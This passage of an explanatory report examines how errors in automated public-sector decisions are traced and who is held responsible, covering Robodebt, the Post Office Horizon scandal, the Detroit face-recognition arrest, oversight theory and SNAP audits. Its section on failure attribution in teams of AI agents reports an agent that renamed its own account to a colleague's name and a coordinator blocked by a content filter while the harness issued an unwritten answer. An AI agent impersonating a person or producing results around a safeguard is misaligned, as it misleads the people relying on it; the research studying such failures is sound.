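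Reviewing individual case files could narrow down the cause. In 2022 the University of Groningen proposed searching them for a demonstrable link between reclaimed benefits and the removal of children from their homes, according to a minister's answer to the Tweede Kamer. The cabinet said in September 2026 that it would have files reassessed on request, according to Nieuws.nl's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari*. But on 2 December EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing* reported that the government had still not approved the Groningen plan and that most of the children did not know the grounds for their removal. Files also contain only what officials thought worth writing down, so if a social worker never asked why the rent was unpaid, the file will not mention the tax authority.

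### Comparisons that can identify a cause

An agency can avoid much of this difficulty by planning the comparison before it makes a change. The strongest method is a random holdout, in which the agency keeps a randomly chosen group on the old process. Because the group is random, any large difference between its results and everyone else's probably comes from the change.

Dunn's agency could test its online form and its ten-day deadline together by dividing 40,000 claimants at random into four groups, one for each combination in the table. With 10,000 people in each group, it would estimate the interaction at 190 suspensions, give or take about 56. With only 1,000 in each, it would expect 10, 15, 16 and 40 suspensions. The last number would stand out, but the first three could easily differ by chance.

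The agency would also have to contact a random sample of the suspended people in every group to find out which suspensions were wrongful. It would be treating similar claimants differently, which some laws forbid and many people would resent. A small trial is easier to defend if the agency does not know which process is better, restores wrongly stopped payments quickly and would otherwise expose everyone to the new process at once. HMRC had too few experienced staff to check everyone's payroll records in 2025, but they could have checked the records for a random group of matches. HMRC would then have known within weeks how many people the missing check was harming.

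In a staggered introduction, everyone gets the change, but at different times. An agency with 20 offices might shorten the deadline in five of them each month, choosing the order at random, and compare the offices that have changed with those still waiting. A postal strike would affect both groups, so managers would be less likely to mistake its effects for those of the deadline. The method needs offices that do not share caseloads and enough time for the effect to appear before the next group switches, so monthly steps are too fast if complaints take eight weeks to arrive.

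After a change has happened, the agency can estimate its effect by comparing results before and after it with those of a group that did not change. Suppose one region shortens its deadline and wrongful suspensions rise from 100 to 200 per 10,000 forms. In a neighbouring region that kept the old deadline, they rise from 100 to 140 because of a postal strike. The estimated effect of the shorter deadline is the difference between the two increases, or 60 wrongful suspensions per 10,000 forms. This works only if suspensions would have risen equally in both regions had neither changed its deadline. Several years of monthly figures can show whether the two rates moved together in the past, but cannot guarantee that they would have continued to. CBS used the same reasoning when it compared victims with matched families before and after the wrongful corrections.

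Shared data can spoil all these comparisons. If the benefits agency sends a false debt to the housing office, an error that started in the other group may harm a claimant in the holdout group, for example because she lives with someone in that other group. Assigning whole towns to each process would reduce this problem but make the estimate less precise, because there are far fewer towns than people.

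### Complete decision logs

A decision log records how the software and staff reached each result. To help investigators trace an error to its cause, it needs the value, source and date of every input, the version of the rule or model, any threshold, the software's result, what the operator saw and changed, and where the agency sent the outcome. In Dunn's case, the log would show that the tax office supplied a figure of 520 dollars on the day of the decision. The investigator would then check the payroll file rather than the formula.

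For rule-based software, a log also lets programmers test a change without affecting anyone. They can run last month's 10,000 cases through the old and new versions and list every person whose result differs. If there are two changes, they can test each one separately and then both together, which covers all the combinations that HMRC lacks.

However, replay cannot reproduce how people would have behaved. Both versions of the agency's review process send the same 10,000 forms, so rerunning them would show nothing about claimants who log in too late. Studying those claimants requires a trial with real people, or at least a record of when each person opened the form. A log also covers only the part of a cascade that its owner controls. If the tax office doesn't record where its figures came from, investigators cannot trace Dunn's supplement back any further than that office.

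### Mapping hazards before anyone is harmed

Engineers in aviation and energy also look for dangerous combinations in advance. One method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), assumes that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, because nothing keeps the whole system within safe limits. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA to Avola, software that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies legal rules that people have written into it, and a caseworker makes the final decision.

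The analysis has four steps, which the analysts repeat as they learn more:

1. They list the losses to prevent, such as wrongly refusing someone a benefit.
2. They draw a map of who controls what, and of the feedback each controller gets. For Avola the map runs from the citizen and caseworker up to the city council and national government.
3. They look for unsafe actions. An action can be unsafe because someone omits it, takes it when it is not needed, or takes it too early, too late or for too long.
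4. They work out scenarios in which an unsafe action and bad conditions lead to a loss.

Eight people from the city, municipal ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups took part in the study, and six of them joined the mapping workshops. One scenario begins with an out-of-date entry in a government register. Avola, the decision software, applies the law correctly to the wrong data, and a caseworker who believes the software simply implements the law accepts the result. The citizen's complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. If nobody collects complaints and looks for patterns, the developer never gets a request to change anything, and the same fault affects the next applicant.

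In another scenario, an ombudsman tries to investigate but cannot tell how the software was tested. The city mentioned "legal tests" in its own assessment but did not describe them. When asked which error measures it used, the city answered that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Even if errors are rare, the city could not tell without a count whether an update had made them more common, or which part of the update was responsible.

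De Troya and colleagues found no evidence of violations of fundamental rights, and their scenarios are hypothetical. The method cannot show how often a scenario occurs or which cause contributed most to a harm. The workshops also included no caseworkers, developers or benefit claimants, who might have pointed out other routes to harm. The map is useful for showing where an agency would need records and comparisons. At Dunn's agency, the third step would raise the possibility of suspending someone who has not yet seen the form. Neither the team moving the form online nor the team shortening the deadline had reason to consider this when working separately.

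### Finding the faulty step in a team of AI agents

Critics of the United Arab Emirates' plan worry that the cause of a failure will be hard to reconstruct when AI agents act in sequence, and researchers have begun to measure how hard it is. They give a language model the complete transcript of a task that a team of agents failed and ask it where things went wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the correct answer as the earliest step whose error ultimately caused the failure. Step accuracy is the share of failures in which the model picks exactly that step, and agent accuracy is the share in which it picks the right agent, even if it picks the wrong step.

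A standard test, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs in which people have labelled the responsible agent and step. *DeFA* (October 2026) includes results for a common baseline method that examines the transcript one step at a time. The method found the exact step in 22 to 27 per cent of runs and the right agent in 41 to 47 per cent, depending on which of three language models it used. It came within three steps in about 60 per cent of runs.

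That last figure is less impressive than it looks because about two-thirds of the runs are typically only nine or ten steps long. If a guess counts as correct when it is within three steps, guessing the middle covers most of the transcript. Longer runs are harder. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), which used a small language model, many guesses on these runs missed by more than 30 steps. Newer methods do better than the baseline. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gets higher step accuracy by modelling how an error spreads, but all the methods it compares are much better at finding the agent than the step.

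These scores also depend on whether the human labels are right. A larger test, Who&When Pro, avoids this problem by using failures that its developers caused deliberately. They inserted one error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause (*ReCast*, 2026). But because each failure comes from a single error, Who&When Pro does not test whether a method would recognise two changes that do harm only together, as the online form and the short deadline did.

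*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) looks closely at 95 failed runs and describes one agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of finding Turner in the company chat, sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. An investigator who looked only at the end of the run would see that the agent waited too long but would miss that it had asked the wrong person.

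This gap between cause and symptom was typical. The median fault entered 18 per cent of the way through a run and became visible much later. In 37 of the 88 runs from Who&When, Wang and colleagues placed the origin earlier than the step people had labelled as decisive. In 72 per cent of all runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs, so individual judgements may be wrong, although it had to cite a specific place in the transcript for each one.

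A simple text search of the 58 longer Who&When runs found that in 26 of them, a content filter had stopped the agent that coordinated the others, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The human labels could not record this cause, and in most of these runs the label names a different agent. An agency that logged only the agents' messages could make the same mistake and spend months retraining an agent when the fault was in the software that ran it.

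## How responsibility is divided and who is blamed

After an agency traces a harm to its cause, it still has to decide who should answer for it and who should prevent the next one, and these may be different people. The official who approved a bad rule may have left years ago, and the caseworker who applied it cannot change it. At least six parties shaped the decision to cut Carol Dunn's supplement from $75 to $60, not counting the employer who sent the wrong payroll file.

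| Who | Part in Dunn's case | What they can know | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator | Lets the agency use tax records to set benefits | The aims of the law and general evidence about errors | The law, usually after months or years |
| Policy team | Decides to treat a mismatch as undeclared earnings | Statistics and pilot results, seldom single files | The rule, the letters and the deadlines |
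| Data owner (the tax office) | Supplies the figure of 520 dollars | Where the figure came from, but often not how others use it | The record and the terms for sharing it |
| Vendor | Builds the software and the caseworker's screen | The code, the known bugs and the test results | The program, if the contract allows or the agency pays |
| Manager | Sets targets and staffing | Backlogs, complaints and override rates | The time per case, and whether to report a pattern |
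| Operator | Approves the lower payment | One file, and whatever Dunn explains | One payment, if the screen permits it |

The caseworker can learn the most about Dunn but has the least power to change anything. The policy team could protect all 2,000 claimants whose holiday pay the payroll program counts twice, but it never speaks to any of them. The vendor's choices are especially hard for others to examine. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* describes this problem with software that helps British prosecutors search for evidence they must give the defence. The prosecutors rely on other people's design and training decisions, and the vendor may treat the details as commercial secrets.

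### Many hands, responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). The problem is that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. In Dunn's case, no single contribution was enough to cause the harm. The wrong payroll figure would have harmed her little if the policy team had required a telephone call before any cut, and the rule about mismatches would not have harmed her if the figure had been right.

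Thompson preferred to ask of each official whether they contributed to the outcome and whether they acted knowingly and freely, and then to test their excuses. He rejected the common approach of blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known nothing about the decision. He also rejected the common approach of blaming the whole organisation, because it treats a clerk who objected the same as the manager who overruled the clerk.

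One such excuse is that someone else would have done the same. Suppose a committee of five votes unanimously to drop a safety check, when three votes would have been enough. No single vote changed the result, but if that excused each member, nobody would be responsible for a decision all five made. Ignorance is a better excuse, though Thompson limited it too. Senior officials can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if they foresaw that mistakes of that kind were likely. A head of department who has never seen Dunn's file can therefore share responsibility for what happened to her.

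The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally hold a machine's maker or user responsible because they can predict and control what it does. Matthias argued that this reasoning can fail for a machine that keeps learning while in use, because neither the maker nor the user can predict its behaviour even in principle. Blaming them would then be unfair, and nobody else is left to blame. Society would have to either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some harms.

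This argument applies to fewer systems than people often assume. It does not apply to Dunn's income formula, which anyone can work through by hand. It hardly applies to a fraud model that stops learning before the agency starts using it, because the agency can first measure how often the model is wrong and about whom.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In one of Elish's cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators received much of the blame even though an indicator had led them to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open.

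In a problem of many hands, several people are each partly responsible, and an investigator has to work out what each contributed. In a responsibility gap, nobody qualifies as responsible. In a moral crumple zone, the blame falls on someone other than the people responsible. The distinction matters because an agency that wrongly describes a problem of many hands as a responsibility gap is claiming that nobody could have known.

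### Whether public failures leave a real gap

The best reply to Matthias, at least for government, is the record of past failures. Robodebt's officials had legal advice against income averaging before they sent the first letter. The Dutch cabinet refused the hardship clause its advisers recommended, and HMRC staff decided at a workshop to move the payroll check to the end of the process. None of these failures depended on a machine that learned something unforeseen. People with the power to decide otherwise made each choice, and in two of the three cases someone had warned them.

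Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, gave a more general reply in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015). She argued that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on human decisions about who must answer for a system, which people can make before they switch it on. A government that lets AI agents suspend benefits without keeping records has chosen not to be able to explain the suspensions.

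Someone who agrees with Matthias could answer that taking a risk is not the same as causing a particular harm. The government could foresee that its agents would make some wrongful suspensions but perhaps not that they would, say, alter records in another department's database. Thompson's test covers much of this ground, since officials only have to expect mistakes of that kind. A real gap would remain if the kind of mistake was itself unforeseeable after honest testing. That may happen more often as agents take on longer tasks, but it does not describe any of the large scandals so far. (These are a biased sample, because inquiries find it easiest to assign responsibility where officials left a paper trail.)

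Elish's idea also has limits, because operators sometimes have real control and use it badly. Allegheny County's screeners could open a family's records and reject the score, so it would be reasonable to hold them responsible for ignoring an obvious danger. Before blaming an operator, an investigator should find out whether that person had the information to notice the error, the time to look for it and the authority to correct it.

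### How divided responsibility prevents repairs

Dividing responsibility also makes faults last longer. If Dunn complains, the tax office can truthfully reply that it recorded what her employer sent, the benefits agency that it applied the rule to an official figure, and the housing office that it checked the debt register as its procedure requires. Each answer closes a complaint without correcting the fault, which is that a payroll figure was treated as proof of concealed income. That happens between the offices, where no one is responsible for checking. Similarly, in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, policy staff and lawyers each relied on the other.

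The tax office also has little financial reason to fix the error. If the double-counted holiday pay costs 2,000 claimants 15 dollars a week each, they lose 30,000 dollars a week in total. A repair costing the tax office 150,000 dollars would save them that much in five weeks. But the tax office would gain almost nothing, because it already refunds any extra tax at the end of the year.

The presence of a reviewer can also make everyone less careful. Suppose a new system has faults that would produce 1,000 wrong decisions. Thorough testing before launch would prevent 90 per cent of them, leaving 100, and a careful reviewer would catch 60 per cent of those, leaving 40. Now suppose the developers test less because they know a person will check the results, and prevent only 70 per cent, leaving 300. The reviewer trusts the software because the developers have tested it, and catches only 20 per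 cent of those, leaving 240. That is six times as many wrong decisions as in the first case, and more than twice as many as thorough testing alone would have left.

Although the figures are invented, the incentive is real, and it gives some support to Green's argument that promising human oversight helps faulty tools get adopted. When the failure is discovered, the developers can blame the reviewer for not checking, and the reviewer can blame the developers for not testing.

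### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

In October 2018 someone stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a still from the security video through face recognition software, which matched it to Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft. Kashmir Hill's *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020), in the New York Times, recounts what followed. The match came with a warning that it was not a positive identification or sufficient grounds for an arrest. Detroit police put Williams's photograph in a six-photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but not seen the theft itself. The contractor picked Williams, and officers arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

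The line-up added almost no evidence, though it seemed to confirm the match. The software had picked Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so a person comparing six faces with the same video would probably pick him too, even if he was innocent.

Police leaders and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators, saying they should have treated the match only as a lead. This criticism had some merit, because the detectives had a written warning and could have checked where Williams was that day. They had far more control than the operators at Three Mile Island.

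But the detectives' superiors also knew about the danger. James Craig, then the police chief, said in June 2020 that the software would misidentify people about 96 per cent of the time if officers relied on it alone. The general manager of DataWorks Plus, the vendor, told Hill that the company did not formally measure its systems' accuracy. Anyone who believed Craig's estimate had good reason to stop detectives from basing a line-up on a match alone.

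Detroit accepted such a rule only in June 2024, when it settled Williams's lawsuit and agreed to review earlier cases. Before then, in February 2023, officers had arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match and another photo line-up. Craig's successor blamed poor investigative work. The investigators did work poorly in both cases, but blaming them did not change the procedure that produced both line-ups.

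### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

Britain's Post Office is state-owned, but subpostmasters, who are mostly self-employed, run many of its branches. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by the Japanese company Fujitsu. Errors in Horizon could make money seem to disappear. If Horizon recorded a £500 deposit twice, for example, the branch would appear £500 short. The Post Office made subpostmasters pay for such shortfalls and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

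About 1,000 people were prosecuted and only 50 to 60 avoided conviction, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. Some 236 went to prison. Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, found in July 2025 that Fujitsu employees knew Horizon had bugs and that Post Office officials should have known. He also found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of how the Post Office treated them, according to Computer Weekly's *Top 10 Post Office scandal stories of 2025* (2025). Subpostmasters closely fit Elish's description, since they could not inspect or correct the software but were held responsible for its results and lost savings and liberty.

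A rule of evidence made it harder for them to defend themselves. Until 2000, English law required anyone relying on computer evidence in a criminal case to show that the system had worked properly, as the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* explains. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, had recommended that courts instead presume that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time" unless there was contrary evidence. It meant this to include computers, according to IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020).

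The evidence that the software was at fault was inside Horizon, where only Fujitsu and the Post Office could look. More than 500 subpostmasters had to bring a civil case to prove the fault, and the Post Office spent about £100 million of public money fighting them. Parliament passed a law in 2024 that had quashed 611 convictions by the time The Justice Gap published *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026).

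The presumption still applies. In March 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed abolishing it but withdrew their amendment after the government offered to change court rules instead (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)). On 1 May, the committee that writes those rules approved a draft for consultation with the peers who had taken part in the debate (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026)).

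The draft is narrower than the amendment and would not abolish the presumption. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) places it in Part 20, on hearsay evidence, and describes it as encouraging compliance with conditions already in statute. The draft did not appear in the next set of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October. Those rules did not change Part 20.

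### What happened to the officials behind Robodebt

Australia's royal commission on Robodebt could compel witnesses, and it identified the officials involved. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which in June 2024 declined to investigate any of them. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reproduces the NACC's reasons: the royal commission had already explored their conduct, new evidence was unlikely, and the NACC could not impose a sanction, but the Public Service Commission could.

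The Public Service Commission was already investigating five of the six, along with other officials, according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*. In September 2024 the commission announced that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct a total of 97 times. Agency heads could reprimand, fine or demote those who still worked for the government, but could not impose these penalties on those who had left, including two former department heads.

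The NACC investigated the six after an outside inquiry into its refusal to do so, and published a 445-page report in 2026. On Line Opinion's *Australia’s anti-corruption commissions have gone too far* notes that the NACC found corrupt conduct by only two of those referred and that no prosecution followed.

The Independent Australia opinion piece *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticises the NACC for hearing 39 witnesses in private. It also cites reporting that the findings all but exonerated Scott Morrison, the social services minister when the scheme began, and Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran it. Morrison, later prime minister, apologised in parliament in 2020 without admitting legal liability, according to TRT World's *Australia to probe scheme that ripped $1.2B from welfare recipients*.

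More people may have been responsible than the two found corrupt, because an official can ignore warnings or fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt. The lack of prosecutions does not point to a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, since the averaging was simple arithmetic and lawyers had objected to it. So few people were held to account partly because Australia also divides the job of holding officials to account. The royal commission could expose officials but not punish them, the Public Service Commission's findings carried no penalty for anyone who had resigned or retired, and the NACC initially deferred to the other two.

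### Four remedies

Agencies could make one senior official responsible for an entire automated process, from the incoming data to the last letter. HMRC's Child Benefit checks had no such official. The official would find it harder to plead ignorance, because finding faults would be part of the job, and caseworkers who spotted a pattern would have someone to tell. But the official needs the power to pause the system and the money to repair it. Otherwise they would only be a more senior person to blame for errors they couldn't fix. An official at the benefits agency has no authority over the tax office, so a process that crosses agencies needs either an official above both or a written agreement about who repairs what. Since senior officials change jobs often, their duties should include giving their successors a list of known faults.

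An agency that supplies data could owe duties to the people its data describes, such as stating what a record cannot prove, keeping a list of everyone who receives it and telling those recipients about any correction. Article 19 of the GDPR already requires organisations to pass corrections on to recipients unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. This would help Dunn only if the benefits agency then recalculated her supplement, so recipients also need a duty to act on corrections. A duty to warn is weaker still, as HMRC had the Home Office's warning about the travel data and still went ahead without the payroll check.

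Making vendors pay for faults would give them a reason to disclose bugs early. At present, whether they pay depends largely on the contract and on goodwill. Fujitsu's European head told a parliamentary committee in January 2024 that the company was "morally obligated" to contribute to the cost of the Horizon scandal. More than two years later it had paid nothing, according to Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu UK pays staff bonuses as it sits on Post Office scandal contribution*. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* puts payments to victims at about £1.73 billion by 30 September 2026.

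General product law will not make software vendors liable for payments that benefit claimants lose. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product from 9 December 2026, but it covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data. Agencies would have to write liability for lost payments into their contracts. Vendors would probably charge more in return, and they might insist on a clause that leaves the final decision to an official, which would move the blame back to the operator. Vendor liability also does little when the software does exactly what the agency ordered, as Robodebt's did.

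The remaining proposal is to reverse the burden of proof, so that anyone relying on a computer's output must show that it is correct. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee warned of "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove in every case that a computer had worked. A shop's till receipt or a phone's call log could then require an expert witness. In the Lords debate that March, Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, had pointed out that France, Germany and India have stricter rules than England and their courts still function. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how burdensome those rules are or how many errors they catch.

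The amendment that the peers withdrew was more moderate than the committee's warning suggests. It would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Most till receipts would have been admitted without argument. *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025) also favours a flexible test that requires the prosecution to prove more as the system becomes more complex. The weak point is that someone has to be able to challenge the evidence. Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate how someone could contest a computer's output without access to the system that produced it (Parallel Parliament). A subpostmaster in 2005 could have testified that the money was never missing but could not have identified the bug. A reversed burden would therefore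 need a low threshold for raising a doubt, and a duty to hand over error logs once someone has raised one.

A proposed Rule 707 for United States courts would apply when a party presents an AI system's analysis in place of a human expert's, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rules governing AI in courtrooms lag behind tech advancement*. In May 2026 the committee responsible revised the proposal and postponed it for further study (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026)).

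Benefit agencies could reverse the burden of proof without waiting for the criminal courts. Robodebt required people to disprove a debt with old payslips. If the burden were reversed, Dunn would only have to say that 520 dollars was wrong, and the agency would have to get the weekly figures from her employer before it took any money. If the agency finds 20,000 mismatches a week and a quarter of the claimants dispute them, 40-minute checks of the disputed cases would occupy about 95 reviewers, compared with 381 for checking everyone. More agencies could afford this, but it protects only people who reply. When a decision would stop someone's payments altogether, the agency should have to prove its case even if the claimant doesn't reply, because they may never have seen the letter.

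## Checking the whole system instead of single cases

Even if an agency has to prove each debt, someone still has to check thousands of debts one at a time. Governments can also require the agency to prove that the whole system works, both before it goes into use and while it runs.

### Proof and approval before use

Green, who collected the 41 oversight policies, calls this approach institutional oversight. Under it, an agency would have to justify two things in writing before it could use an algorithm in a high-stakes decision.

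The agency would first have to show that the algorithm belongs in the decision. Green would ban some uses outright, such as face recognition by the police. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has done in rigorous, public tests. If the software tests well and the decision follows fixed rules, as with Carol Dunn's income formula, software can make most of the decision, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the software is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people should decide alone. In cases between these two, people should decide by default, and the agency should add an algorithm only if research shows that it helps them.

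The agency would also need evidence that its human check works. Green suggests testing the check first on laypeople, which is quick and cheap, then on practitioners in a laboratory, and monitoring overrides after launch. The Joint Research Centre's experiment with hiring and banking professionals, which was much like the test on practitioners, found that they overruled a discriminatory model no more often than a fair one. An agency that planned to rely on such people to block a discriminatory model would have learned this in advance from such a test.

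The public or an elected body would then have to approve the justification. Green's model for this at the local level is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology. They must first publish a report on its uses and effects, which the council discusses at an open meeting.

HMRC's Child Benefit checks might well have passed such a review, because the damage came from changes staff made after the pilot. Approval would therefore have to cover the procedure as well as the software, and expire if the agency dropped a safeguard or greatly increased the number of people affected. Requiring a public review of every change would go too far, because it would also delay repairs.

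Public approval may also do little to protect unpopular groups. The Dutch parliament shared the blame for the rigid childcare benefit law, and Australian ministers kept defending Robodebt after newspapers reported incorrect debts.

### What an effective reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful about individual reviewers. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person meets four conditions. Cases from earlier sections show how reviewers can fail to meet each one.

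| Condition | What it requires | A case where it was weak or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change the result or its effects | Australian aged-care delegates could not replace the algorithm's funding level |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough to recognise a risk and what would reduce it | HMRC's temporary staff had little except the travel match |
| Self-control | The person can choose an action and carry it through, which takes attention | Mackworth's volunteers missed more signals after half an hour |
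| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk | Polish clerks feared trouble if they overrode a profile |

On this account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so a reviewer with no real choice is a poor person to blame. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that people tend to feel this themselves. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one.

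Green and Sterz and colleagues disagree less about the evidence than it may seem. Green accepts that better design and training could improve oversight, and Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that studies of oversight have had mixed results. They do differ on what an agency should do when nobody has tested its reviewers. Green would assume that the reviewers can't do the job and keep the system out of use until the agency proved that they can. Sterz and colleagues set no such default. They list conditions that designers can work towards and treat effectiveness as a matter of degree.

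Sterz and colleagues judge oversight mainly by whether it reduces risk, while Green argues that even a perfect reviewer could make an unjust system harder to oppose. For example, if an officer caught every false face match, the police would still be just as able to track people across a city.

Green's default seems safer for government, partly because the four conditions are hard to verify from documents alone. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge is "sufficient" because it depends on context. An agency could point to a training course and declare the knowledge condition met. To find out whether its reviewers know enough, it would have to measure how many errors they catch, which is the kind of evidence Green demands.

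A reviewer who meets all four conditions still sees only the cases that reach her. Gaube and colleagues, who include two of Sterz's co-authors, therefore add other layers of oversight. One person corrects individual results, others study results in bulk and can retrain or redesign the system, and compliance officers enforce the rules. The people who study results in bulk need ways to measure errors without relying on complaints.

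### What 300 correct cases prove

The simplest way to check a whole system is to recheck cases chosen at random. If a share p of all results is wrong, the chance that n random cases are all correct is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. An auditor who finds no errors in 300 cases can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. If the auditor found one error, the limit would rise to about 1.6 per cent.

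At 40 minutes a case, 300 checks take 200 hours, or less than six weeks of one reviewer's time. But the result is easy to overstate:

- It covers the whole caseload and may not hold for a small group. If only 30 of the 300 claimants are disabled, the limit for disabled claimants is about 10 per cent.
- A rare fault can escape the sample. If a payroll program harms 2,000 of a million claimants, there is a 55 per cent chance that none of them will be among the 300.
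- The auditor has to be able to recognise an error. One who notices only half of them can support a limit of only 2 per cent.

An agency can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some in the queue. Suppose it adds 100 invented cases with known faults, and reviewers catch 60. If they catch real errors at the same rate and have found 180 of them, there were probably about 300, and reviewers missed about 120. With only 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 50 to 70 per cent.

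The larger danger is that planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of the planted errors but only 30 per cent of the real ones, the same 180 discoveries mean that reviewers missed 420 real errors. The agency should model its planted errors on faults that have actually occurred. It also needs to plant some correct cases that look suspicious, to measure how often reviewers overturn correct results.

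Auditors can use an invented case to test several agencies together. The tax office could add an invented worker with double-counted holiday pay to its files, and auditors could record which agencies questioned the figure and how long a correction took to reach each agency. The payment software would have to recognise the case so that no money went out, but the reviewers should not know that the worker was invented.

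### Caps and automatic stops

A cap on new cases limits how many people a fault can harm before anyone notices it, as with HMRC's restart at 50 enquiries a week. It also slows the rollout. An agency that doubles the cap every four weeks, as long as the results look sound, needs nine doublings, or 36 weeks, to get from 50 cases a week to 20,000. If the system works well, the agency loses most of its benefit during those months.

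An automatic stop halts new decisions when a warning figure reaches a preset limit. Suppose an agency makes 500 decisions a week and normally reverses 2 per cent of them, or 10. The number varies by chance, so a limit of 11 would often stop the system needlessly. A limit of 20 would cause a false alarm only about once in six years. If a fault pushed reversals up to 5 per cent, the stop would have an 87 per cent chance of triggering in the first week those reversals came in.

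That calculation assumes that wrong decisions get reversed. If only one in five of the extra wrong decisions led to a reversal, the weekly count would rise from 10 to about 13, and the stop would take around six months on average to trigger. Managers could also keep the count down by granting fewer reversals. It is therefore safer to link the stop to errors found in a random audit as well.

The agency also has to decide what happens to people during a stop. Claimants keep their money if it halts new suspensions, but applicants get nothing if it halts the processing of new applications, so it would need staff to process those by hand. With an automatic stop, nobody has to persuade a senior official that there is a problem. Robodebt had no such stop, so the decision remained with officials even after they had received many warnings.

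### Food-aid audits in the United States

SNAP, the American food-aid programme, has a large audit of this kind. The states, which run the programme, review a sample of about 50,000 cases a year, and the federal agriculture department rechecks about half of them, according to *USDA*, a FOX 5 New York news report. The national payment error rate, which counts both overpayments and underpayments, was 10.62 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year, as Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. Most of these errors are unintentional.

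The audit also triggers action when a state's error rate reaches 6 per cent. The state must submit a plan to correct the causes, and in most cases it will have to pay 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the cost of benefits from as early as October 2027 (USDA). Unlike an automatic stop, this lets the state keep using the same procedures. It is also slow, since the first payments may depend on errors made in 2025.

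The payment error rate leaves out families whom a state wrongly turns away. Suppose 900 households have simple finances and an 8 per cent error rate, while 100 have irregular wages and a 30 per cent error rate. If every household receives the same benefit, the overall rate is 10.2 per cent. If the state wrongly refused all 100 households with irregular wages, the rate would fall to 8 per cent.

The department checks refusals separately. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service found some fault in 44.5 per cent of the denials, terminations and suspensions reviewed for 2023, up from 23 per cent in 2016. Far fewer than 44.5 per cent of these households may have been entitled to food aid, because the measure also counts faulty procedures and late or unclear notices. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* explains that an unclear notice counts as an error even if the refusal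 was correct. The new cost share depends only on the payment error rate, so states have a stronger financial reason to reduce wrong payments than wrong refusals. Penalising wrong refusals too would make the incentives more balanced.

### Following one person across agencies

An audit of a single agency samples that agency's decisions. To see how errors combine across agencies, auditors have to sample people and collect every decision about each of them from every agency.

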